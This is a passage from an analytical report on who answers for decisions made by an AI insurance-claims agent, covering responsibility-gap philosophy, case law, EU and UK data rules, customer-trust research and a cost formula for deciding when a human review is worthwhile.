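| Legal liability | Having to pay compensation or face a penalty | The insurer, which promised to cover fire |

Responsibility for a decision can mean having caused it, being liable for it, deserving blame for it, or having to explain and correct it, and these can fall on different parties. Suppose an insurer, relying on an agent, wrongly refuses a property owner's claim for fire damage. The agent helped to cause the refusal, but it cannot pay compensation. The insurer may be liable even if none of its staff deserves blame, because a promise to pay for fire damage usually has no exception for honest mistakes. A claims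 director who was on holiday when the claim was refused may still have to explain the refusal to the owner and reverse it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
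2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator has it while the machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. Neither of them can therefore justly be held responsible for what it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

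One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer built the learning software correctly, and it has since adjusted itself to the building.

The third premise needs adapting for a claims agent, because the agent's language model usually stays the same between updates. But nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so the insurer still could not have predicted this refusal.

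The insurer could have predicted that the agent would sometimes misapply a policy condition. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it because a statistic about a machine's reliability is no guarantee against errors. This rejection seems too quick. If an insurer knows that about two refusals in a hundred will be wrong, and sends them all out without a second look or an easy way to appeal, it has decided to accept those errors. Its managers controlled that decision, even if they couldn't control which customers would be wrongly refused. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate issue. For an insurer deciding how closely to supervise an agent, this kind of responsibility is the main issue.

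He also anticipates the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify the machine's answers and take responsibility for them. His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and he replies that if every machine could have an expert in control of it, nobody would need the machine. This argument holds for the remote clinic but not for an insurer, which employs adjusters and can save their time by having an agent read 600 invoices. Part of the objection still applies to the insurer, because the more thoroughly an adjuster verifies the agent's work, the less time the agent saves. If the adjuster approves the work quickly enough to save time, they may not have the control that the first premise requires.

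Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that there is a gap but think Matthias described only part of it, the gap in blame. They add gaps in people's ability to explain their decisions to each other, in public bodies' duty to explain themselves to citizens, and in how far designers and users recognise their own duty to prevent harm. Large organisations produced the gap in blame long before learning machines did, an effect known as the problem of many hands. At the insurer, an engineer wrote the agent's instructions, a supplier provided the model, a manager decided which claims it could draft, and an adjuster signed. Each may have acted reasonably. A gap in blame matters because people who can expect to avoid blame have less reason to prevent the next error, and because victims are less likely to receive compensation.

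### Accepting responsibility in advance

One answer is that someone can agree to be responsible before anything goes wrong. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed this in 2015 for autonomous weapons. As a condition of the post, a military commander would accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did. The equivalent at an insurer would be a claims director who agrees, on taking the job, to answer for the agent's mistakes.

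As a proposal about blame, it has a serious flaw. To blame someone is to find fault with what they did, and announcing that someone is responsible does not mean they did anything wrong. Whether the director is to blame for the wholesaler's refusal depends on whether the director tested the agent properly, gave adjusters enough time and fixed problems promptly, not on what the director signed.

The proposal works much better for accountability. People take on duties to explain and correct things whenever they accept a job, and they can fulfil those duties without having done anything wrong. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* argues that they often have such duties already. On his view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. He borrows the case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver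 deserves no blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took.

If Kiener is right, AI leaves too many people answerable rather than none. For an autonomous vehicle, he considers the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and the user. He argues that his principle best explains cases like the lorry driver's, but he doesn't claim to prove it, and a critic could reply that the driver owes the parents sympathy rather than an answer. Still, his account matches what customers of large firms often experience. Having five people to ask is little help to the wholesaler's owner if each refers the question to the next.

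An insurer can solve that problem by choosing beforehand which of them will answer for the decision, though it should probably not choose the adjuster. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* recommends looking to those who controlled the conditions that led to the harm and expected to benefit, which at an insurer usually means the managers who deployed the agent to cut costs. Naming a director gives the owner someone who has to reply, but it does not remove the insurer's own liability or excuse a careless adjuster.

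### The moral crumple zone

When a firm does not name who is responsible for a decision, blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may hold a human operator responsible for a failure the operator had little control over. Elish compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

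Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. A valve left in the wrong position after a test two days earlier blocked the pipes that should have supplied more water, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

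Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that public attention focused on those mistakes and overlooked the people who had designed the control room and neglected the maintenance.

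A claims handler who gets 30 seconds for each of the agent's decisions can read about 120 words at ordinary speed. The inspector's report might run to 3,000 words, which would take more than twelve minutes, and the charger's manual isn't in the file, so the handler could not have discovered that the refusal was wrong. If the insurer disciplines the handler for approving it, the handler is a moral crumple zone. The manager who set a pace of 960 cases in an eight-hour day had far more control over whether anyone would read the manual.

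How much blame the handler deserves depends partly on the error. Suppose the agent had instead queued a payment of £3,900,000 on a claim for £400,000, with both figures on the approval screen. Thirty seconds is plenty of time to notice an extra zero, so a handler who missed it deserves some of the blame. A handler who could have set difficult cases aside for longer review without penalty, but never did, also has a weaker excuse than one whose manager counted every delay against them. A fair investigation would establish what the handler could have found in the time allowed, who set that limit, and why.

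Elish relies on a few well-known accidents and press coverage of them, so her work shows how the pattern arises but not how common it is. It also concerns blame more than money. The wholesaler would sue the insurer, not the handler. The handler might lose a job or a professional reputation but would be unlikely to pay the claim. The insurer can therefore be fully liable in court and still let the handler take the blame internally.

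### How mock jurors judge the reviewer

An experiment on medical negligence suggests that people judge a reviewer more harshly when an AI system got the answer right. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and one over an abnormality in the chest. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains, the researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In the case of the brain bleed, they sided with the patient as follows:

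| What participants learned about AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and some percentage of its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is always right, which would explain why they were more lenient toward the radiologist after hearing the AI's error rate. An insurer that never measures its AI agent's error rate therefore deprives its adjusters of one of their better defences if they are blamed for a mistake.

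These figures also give reviewers a reason to go along with an agent when they privately disagree. Suppose an adjuster and the agent differ on a yes-or-no question, and the adjuster has a chance *r* of being right. Overruling the agent invites the harsher judgement if the adjuster is wrong, so the risk of blame is about 0.75 × (1 − *r*). Going along invites the milder judgement if the agent is wrong, a risk of about 0.5 × *r*. For an adjuster who only wants to avoid blame, overruling is the safer course when

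*r* > 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60%.

An adjuster who is 55% sure the agent is wrong would give the customer a better chance of a correct decision by overruling it, but would be safer from blame by signing. This example is only an illustration, because the participants judged doctors in written scenarios, and none of the scenarios described a radiologist who had seen the bleed and then deferred to the AI. But it adds self-protection to the reasons why approvers defer.

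A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work makes a difference. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a brain bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found fault with the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that reading twice takes longer and that each practice has to weigh the time against the legal risk.

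An adjuster who writes down a view of the claim before opening the agent's draft is doing something similar, and the note may protect the adjuster afterwards. But in the invented case the second reading caught nothing, and participants still gave credit for the careful procedure. An insurer could therefore adopt the same procedure and reduce its legal risk without making better decisions.

### What courts, clients and professions have done

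In practice, courts have had little trouble finding somebody to hold responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had bought a ticket after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applying after the trip. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The British Columbia tribunal hearing the case took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal reasoned that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that a customer has no reason to trust one part of it less than another.

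The tribunal settled who was liable and who had to correct the mistake without needing to find out which employee had configured the chatbot or whether anyone had been careless. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that could only give information. But a firm would find it even harder to deny responsibility for an agent it had authorised to send letters and make payments.

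Courts hold professionals more personally responsible for documents they sign. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. A colleague signed the filing without checking the decisions it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

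The colleague who signed, like the claims handler, approved work without examining it. Unlike the handler, though, a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or so and has a professional duty to do it, so the fine is easy to justify. Two years later, in *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court in London faced more invented citations. It reminded lawyers of their duty to check. It also called on heads of chambers and managing partners, who decide how much training and time a junior lawyer gets, to take practical measures against the problem.

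Deloitte Australia had to answer to the Australian government for errors in a report on a system of welfare penalties, which it delivered in 2025 for about A$440,000. The firm corrected the report only after an academic outside the firm noticed references to publications that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that the team had used a generative AI model, and Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the recommendations still stood.

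Professional rules often establish who is accountable before anyone uses an agent. International auditing standards make one engagement partner responsible for the quality of the whole audit, whichever tools the team uses. In the UK, regulators can penalise a senior manager of an insurer if the firm breaks the rules in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warns of agents that act without human approval, go beyond what their users meant to authorise, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision apply to work done with AI as they do to any other work.

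### When a human review counts in law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

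The right in Article 22 belongs to human beings, so a wholesaler that is a limited company can't invoke it, but a sole trader with the same warehouse and the same fire could.

A firm cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the review must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The handler with 30 seconds may have the authority and competence but cannot consider all that data. A court could well treat the refusal as fully automated, and the insurer would then owe a sole trader rights that it had probably never mentioned.

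In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement had been much more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The credit agency and the lender were separate companies, so it is uncertain whether the ruling applies to an insurer's own agent. But if adjusters follow an agent's recommendations almost every time, a claimant could argue that the recommendation was the decision.

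The UK has since changed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. Firms have more freedom to make such decisions than under the GDPR, except when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still let people contest these decisions and obtain human intervention.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

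These duties have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

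The agent in the warehouse claim would probably fall outside Article 14, because the only insurance uses Annex III lists are risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health cover, not commercial-property claims. Even where Article 14 applies, it mainly concerns what overseers are able to do. A provider can explain automation bias to an adjuster and supply a stop button, but the adjuster may still approve everything. Article 22 sets a more demanding test for the individual review because it depends on whether someone actually considered the case.

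### What a named person needs in order to answer

A firm that wants somebody to answer for an agent's decisions has to give that person information and power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for this, developed at a seminar of researchers from law, psychology, computer science and other fields. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so the firm must appoint and train particular people to do it. They need access to the relevant information and must be able to notice and interpret the warning signs in it. They also need permission to intervene, the skill and willingness to do so, and an intervention they can make in the time available.

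Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight can correct or stop a single output. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases and can change or retrain the system, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The adjuster belongs to the first layer and could have stopped the agent from refusing the wholesaler. But an adjuster sees one file at a time, so could not have discovered that the agent had refused forty other traders for the same bad reason. The claims director could have discovered this with the right records.

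The template that accompanies the framework has entries for decision-making authority, audit logs, incident reports, routes for escalation and the recorded reasons for each decision. Applied to the refused claim, these become fairly specific:

| What the owner may want | Records the director needs | Powers the director needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the refusal | Which documents the agent opened, and the adjuster's own reasons | Access to the whole file and to the agent's log |
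| Proof that a person considered the claim | What the adjuster opened, when and for how long, and any view noted before reading the draft | Control over how much time adjusters get |
| A correction | The manual, the inspector's report and the policy wording | Authority to reverse the refusal and pay |
| Assurance that it won't happen to others | A searchable list of refusals on the same ground, with the version of the agent that drafted each | Authority to stop the agent from drafting such refusals |

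The log of what the adjuster opened matters because the adjuster may have copied the written reason from the agent. If the log shows that the inspector's report was never opened, that proves the adjuster did not check it during the review, though having the report open for eleven minutes doesn't prove that the adjuster thought carefully.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two appointed overseers would each leave a problem to the other. An insurer with both an adjuster and a director should therefore write down which of them acts on what. The researchers tested whether people could complete the template and learn from it, but did not measure whether firms that use it catch more errors. They also warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible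 for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Good records can also affect what the insurer owes. Under the Insurance Act, an insurer with reasonable grounds for disputing a claim does not break its duty to pay on time merely by withholding the money during the dispute, although a court may consider how it handled the claim. A log showing that an adjuster read the inspector's report and looked for the manual before refusing gives the insurer some evidence of reasonable grounds, but the wholesaler could use a log showing only 30 seconds on the approval screen to challenge how the claim was handled.

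## What customers trust and whether a human in the process preserves it

The wholesaler's owner will probably never see that log unless the dispute reaches a court. Customers usually know only the decision, the reasons in the letter and the name at the bottom. Allianz gives customers' trust as a reason for having a person make the final decision on payment, and many customers tell researchers they want a person involved. But a person's name on the letter can reassure customers without changing how the insurer handles their claims.

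### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is what customers believe about a service and what they do as a result, such as buying a policy or accepting a settlement without a second opinion. Trustworthiness is whether the service deserves that trust. If one insurer's AI agent wrongly refuses one claim in a hundred and a rival's human adjusters wrongly refuse five, the AI agent is more trustworthy on that measure, even if every customer prefers the adjusters.

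People often trust a source for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people judged medical advice without knowing who had written it. They rated the AI's answers more trustworthy than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong.

Some people also count on protections they don't have. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the country's financial regulator, asked what someone could do if investment advice from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT went wrong. There is no formal route for redress, but 21% of respondents thought there was, as did 41% of those who already used AI for their personal finances.

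A firm can unintentionally raise customers' trust while making its mistakes harder to find. The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* reports an experiment that tested different ways of explaining an algorithm's credit decisions. Information about the algorithm's inner workings made participants more confident that they could challenge it. An overview of the data it could use helped them notice flaws in its logic but made them worse at noticing errors in the data. An insurer that chose explanations by how much customers liked them could easily pick one that makes errors harder to notice.

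### What customers say they want

Surveys find widespread unease about automated claims. KPMG (2026) found that 55% of UK consumers were not confident that automated claims handling would be fair and accurate, and only 5% were very confident that technology alone would achieve this. According to the trade magazine Insurance Times, 36% of the 2,000 adults surveyed would accept fully automated claims handling in return for cheaper cover. The youngest adults were the most willing to pay for a human to handle claims. Insurance Business' *One in four consumers unconvinced by insurers' use of AI* reports a survey by Guidewire, a software supplier to insurers, in which 39% said being able to refer an AI decision to a human mattered most for building their confidence.

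KPMG and Guidewire both sell to insurers, but academic researchers have found similar attitudes to AI in other serious decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026. Fewer than one in ten would leave it to AI alone to decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. Roughly half (from 45% to 54%, depending on the decision) didn't want AI used at all, so adding a human reviewer would not satisfy them.

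Respondents to the FCA survey were less willing to use an AI tool to look after their insurance policies when it had more autonomy. If the tool only made suggestions, 46% would use it. If it could also switch or renew policies after asking permission each time, 39% would, and if it acted alone on instructions set beforehand, 24% would. Removing the need for permission reduced willingness by 15 points, compared with seven for letting the tool act with permission. But this tool works for the customer, who gives the permission. The result doesn't show that customers would be equally reassured if an AI claims agent had to ask permission from the insurer's own adjuster.

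Nobody in these surveys had to pay the higher premium or wait longer for a human decision. People's stated views of AI can also differ from how they treat its advice. In an experiment reported in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but agreed with both equally often.

### How people react when they learn that AI was involved

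Experiments can avoid some of the weaknesses of surveys by showing everyone the same service and changing only who appears to provide it. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports an influential series of such experiments, run before language models were in common use. People were less willing to use medical care from AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. The main reason was "uniqueness neglect", the worry that AI would overlook what was unusual about their own case. The resistance disappeared when a human made the decision and the AI only supported it.

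That last result is the best evidence that a human in the process preserves trust, but a later experiment suggests otherwise. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions, on subjects such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. They told some participants that a doctor had written the answers, others that an AI had, and the rest that a doctor and an AI had worked together. Participants rated answers credited to AI as less reliable and less empathetic than answers credited to a doctor, and they rated the joint answers no better than the AI ones.

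The two experiments may have had different results because they gave the human different jobs. In the experiment by Longoni and colleagues, the human decided and the AI helped. In the second study by Reis and colleagues, a chatbot supposedly produced the joint answers, and a doctor reviewed them and revised them if necessary. People may trust an expert who uses AI more than an AI whose work an expert checks. If so, an adjuster who signs an agent's letters would reassure customers less than one who visibly runs the claim. This is a guess, since neither study compared the two roles directly, but Reis and colleagues cite another study in which trust rose when people were assured that humans would keep the final decision.

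The effects were also small. In the first study, answers attributed to a doctor were rated about 0.28 standard deviations more reliable than those attributed to an AI. This means that a randomly chosen person who thought a doctor wrote the answers would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who thought an AI did about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. In the second study, participants could save a link to the fictitious service said to have produced the answers. About 19% did so when they thought a doctor ran it, 18.5% when they thought it was an AI, and 23% when they thought it was both, but these differences could be due to chance. Saving a link takes almost no effort, so this is only weak evidence about behaviour, but it shows that a lower rating does not necessarily mean less interest.

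Doctors who use AI can lose trust too. For *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. On a five-point scale, doctors whose advertisements didn't mention AI scored 3.88 for trustworthiness. Those who used AI only for administration scored 3.66, about the same as those who used it for diagnosis or treatment.

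Other features of a service can matter as much as a human's presence. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imaginary clinic visits for a rash. AI made the initial diagnosis in every visit, and the researchers randomly varied the other details.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
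|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| A clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the national regulator, the FDA | No approval | 11.1 |
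| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, which is true over the whole range they tested, starting with an AI worse than an ordinary doctor. But improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only 13 points, less than including a clinician did. An insurer whose agent is already competent might therefore gain more trust by adding a person than by improving the agent. However, respondents knew how well each AI performed and had no reason to doubt it, whereas real customers would have to rely on the insurer's claims.

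The content of a decision probably matters more to customers than whether a person or an AI made it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a 2026 experiment, found that people considered a nurse's advice more credible than an AI's, but the difference was modest compared with the effect of whether the advice seemed intuitive. A wholesaler may not care who approved a payment of £390,000 that arrives in a week, but has a reason to ask who refused one because of some pallets.

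### Mistakes and a little control

Customers who trust an agent at first may stop when they see it make a mistake. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Most were happy to use the algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. They then tended to choose the human, even when they had watched the algorithm do better. The researchers named this algorithm aversion.

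Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that letting people adjust an algorithm's predictions reduced their aversion to using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they paid participants to predict how well high-school students had done on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model and were told that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles. Those who could adjust the predictions also made better forecasts, because more of them relied on the model.

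The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second experiment, 47% chose a model that they could not adjust. Between 68% and 71% chose it when they could adjust it, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. An insurer could apply this by letting the wholesaler correct the agent's stock list before the agent values the claim. That would also improve the valuation if the wholesaler knows about a delivery that the agent missed. (An inflated list is possible too, so the agent would need to see evidence for each correction.)

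But the participants in these experiments were forecasters choosing a tool, and a claimant can't choose which tool the insurer uses. The result is also uncomfortable, because a firm could gain almost as much goodwill by giving customers a trivial amount of control as by giving them a lot, though the participants at least knew exactly how little they could change.

### The unread signature

Suppose two insurers, Alder and Birch, use the same agent with the same instructions, so it reaches identical decisions for both. Both refuse the wholesaler's claim because of the pallets. Alder's letter says that an AI agent assessed the claim. Birch's letter says the same and adds "reviewed and approved by" and the name of an adjuster, who approves every letter at the end of the day without opening any of the files. If Birch's customers trust its decisions more as a result, do they have good reason to?

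It depends on what they expect the adjuster to contribute. A person in the process might supply at least five things:

| What the customer may want | What the adjuster would have to do | Does Birch's adjuster do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Find and correct some of the agent's errors | No |
| Explanation | Understand the reasons and answer questions about them | No, unless the adjuster reads the file later |
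| Appeal | Look at the case again, with the power to change the result | Only if the customer complains |
| Sympathy | Take in what has happened to the customer | No |
| Someone to hold to account | Answer for the decision and put it right | Only if the adjuster has the information and authority to do so |

A signature without a review doesn't make decisions more accurate, since Alder's are just as good. An agent can often explain a decision without a person's help. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, people found the answers equally easy to understand regardless of who they were told had written them. A person's sympathy is harder to replace, though answers attributed to a person and an AI together were rated no more empathetic than those attributed to the AI alone. So customers may doubt the sympathy of a person who only checks an AI's work, as they would be right to do in Birch's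 case.

Birch's customers trust it more than Alder because they believe somebody read their file. Nobody did, so the extra trust is undeserved. Either company could offer a real appeal and a person who can be held to account, without pretending that someone reviewed the refusal beforehand, by printing the name and telephone number of an adjuster who can reopen the claim.

Birch's customers receive the same decisions as Alder's but feel better about them because of the signature. That reassurance has some value to a person whose warehouse has just burned down, but the signature can also do harm, because customers use their trust to decide whether to challenge the insurer. In the experiment reported in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), telling people that a health professional oversaw an AI device cut the odds that they would want a second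 opinion by about a quarter.

Suppose the same reduction applied to insurance, and that Alder and Birch each wrongly refuse 100 claims. If 40 of Alder's customers challenge the refusal, about 33 of Birch's do. If every challenge succeeds, about seven more of Birch's customers go without money they are owed, even though both firms made the same decisions. It makes sense for customers to seek fewer second opinions when a professional has already given one, but Birch's signature discourages them from checking the decision even though signing it involves no further check.

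A signature isn't always deceptive when the signer hasn't reviewed the case. Nobody takes a chief executive's printed name on a letter to a million policyholders as proof that the chief executive studied their policy. Birch's letter is different because it claims that a review took place. It could honestly keep the adjuster's name if the wording changed to "contact this adjuster if you think we are wrong".

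Something close to Birch's practice has happened in American health insurance. *Insurance AI Demands a New Trust Framework*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, recounts a ProPublica investigation which found that the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, with its doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A class action followed in 2023. In another case in the same article, only 0.2% of policyholders appealed, although about 90% of appeals succeeded. Customers therefore rarely checked the decisions, though most of the unchallenged denials may have been correct, since people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. The article argues that when patients found out how often appeals succeeded, they lost trust in the AI, the insurer and the wider system of cover.

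Birch would probably suffer in the same way. Its customers would learn that "reviewed" had been false and might reasonably doubt the rest of the letter, even the true parts. If Birch then had its adjusters read every file, the new letters would still look exactly like the old ones. Alder's customers would learn nothing new, because Alder had already told them.

### Whether to tell customers about the agent

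Alder's openness can reduce trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, examined how disclosing the use of AI for a task affects trust. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. The effect persisted even among people who knew AI well and used it often.

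But the researchers' own summary, published by the University of Arizona, warns that keeping quiet and being found out appears to cost even more. Whether silence pays, in terms of trust alone, therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure costs *d* and exposure costs *e*, silence preserves more trust on average when the chance of exposure is below

*d* / *e*.

If disclosure lowered trust by 18 points and exposure lowered it by 30 (an invented figure), an insurer would do better to stay silent unless it thought the chance of exposure was above 60%. An insurer that handles thousands of claims should be more cautious about staying silent than this suggests, because a single former employee or lawsuit could reveal the practice to all its customers at once.

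The strongest argument for not telling customers that an agent was used is that silence can benefit them as well as the insurer. People rate the same advice lower when they think AI produced it, and in the 2024 experiment they were also less willing to follow it. If the agent's work is good, disclosure can make customers' beliefs less accurate and their choices worse. Suppose the wholesaler receives a fair offer of £390,000, distrusts it because an agent calculated it, and pays an outside assessor 10% of the settlement to negotiate. If the assessor gets no improvement, the disclosure has cost the wholesaler £39,000. Firms don't tell customers which spreadsheet they used, and one could argue that they needn't disclose an accurate agent either.

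This argument assumes that the insurer knows how accurate its agent is and would stay silent only if the agent were accurate. But an insurer with a bad agent has a stronger motive to hide it, and customers can't tell whether a silent insurer's agent is good or bad. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Silence wouldn't remove bias either, because people who didn't know the source of medical advice overrated the AI's wrong answers. Disclosure also helps customers find mistakes. A wholesaler who knows that an agent added up the invoices can ask for the list and look for the delivery it counted twice.

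The case for telling customers about AI seems stronger than the case for silence when a decision affects their money, even where the law doesn't require disclosure. The case for silence works better as an argument against uninformative labels. The wholesaler can't judge from "We use AI" whether the valuation is sound, and mentioning AI that only schedules appointments may reduce trust without any benefit. A useful letter would include what the agent decided, whether anyone read the file, how often an independent check had found such decisions wrong, and who could change the decision.

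This kind of disclosure might not restore all the trust lost by mentioning AI. Risk & Insurance's *Insurance Customers Welcome AI* reports a J.D. Power survey in which only 26% of customers believed that insurers and policyholders would share the benefits of AI equally. Customers who suspect that an insurer bought its AI agent to pay them less have little reason to be reassured by an adjuster who works for the same insurer. They would learn more from figures on how often the agent's mistakes favour the insurer.

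## When a human review is worth its cost

An insurer that counts its agent's mistakes can also use the count to decide where to spend its adjusters' time. To do this, it also needs to know how much a mistake costs, how often a reviewer catches one, and how much a review costs.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets a claim wrong, and *L* the loss if it does. Without a review, the insurer loses *p* × *L* per claim on average. A review costs *c*, which includes the adjuster's time and the harm from the delay. In return, the adjuster finds and corrects a share *d* of the agent's errors, known as the catch rate, and so saves *p* × *d* × *L*. But adjusters make mistakes too. If they overturn a share *f* of the agent's correct results, and each of these mistakes costs *M*, the review adds a loss of (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*. A review therefore pays when

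*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of claims wrong, the adjuster catches 60% of those errors, and a review costs £40. The adjuster also overturns 1% of correct results, which costs £500 each time. The average cost of a review is then £40 + £4.90 = £44.90. A review catches an error in 1.2% of claims, so it pays when an error would cost more than about £3,740.

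*L* is the cost of the error, which may be much less than the size of the claim. On the warehouse claim, counting a £15,000 delivery twice would make the insurer overpay by that amount, so a review saves £180 on average, four times what it costs. On the £300 claim for the contents of a failed freezer, the insurer would lose only £300 even if it paid the whole claim by mistake, so a review saves £3.60 on average.

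A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic, because reviewers readily go along with an agent. If they catch only 10% of errors, a review saves £40 on average and costs £44.90, so it is not worthwhile even when an error would cost £20,000.

| Agent's error rate | Catch rate | Loss above which a review pays |
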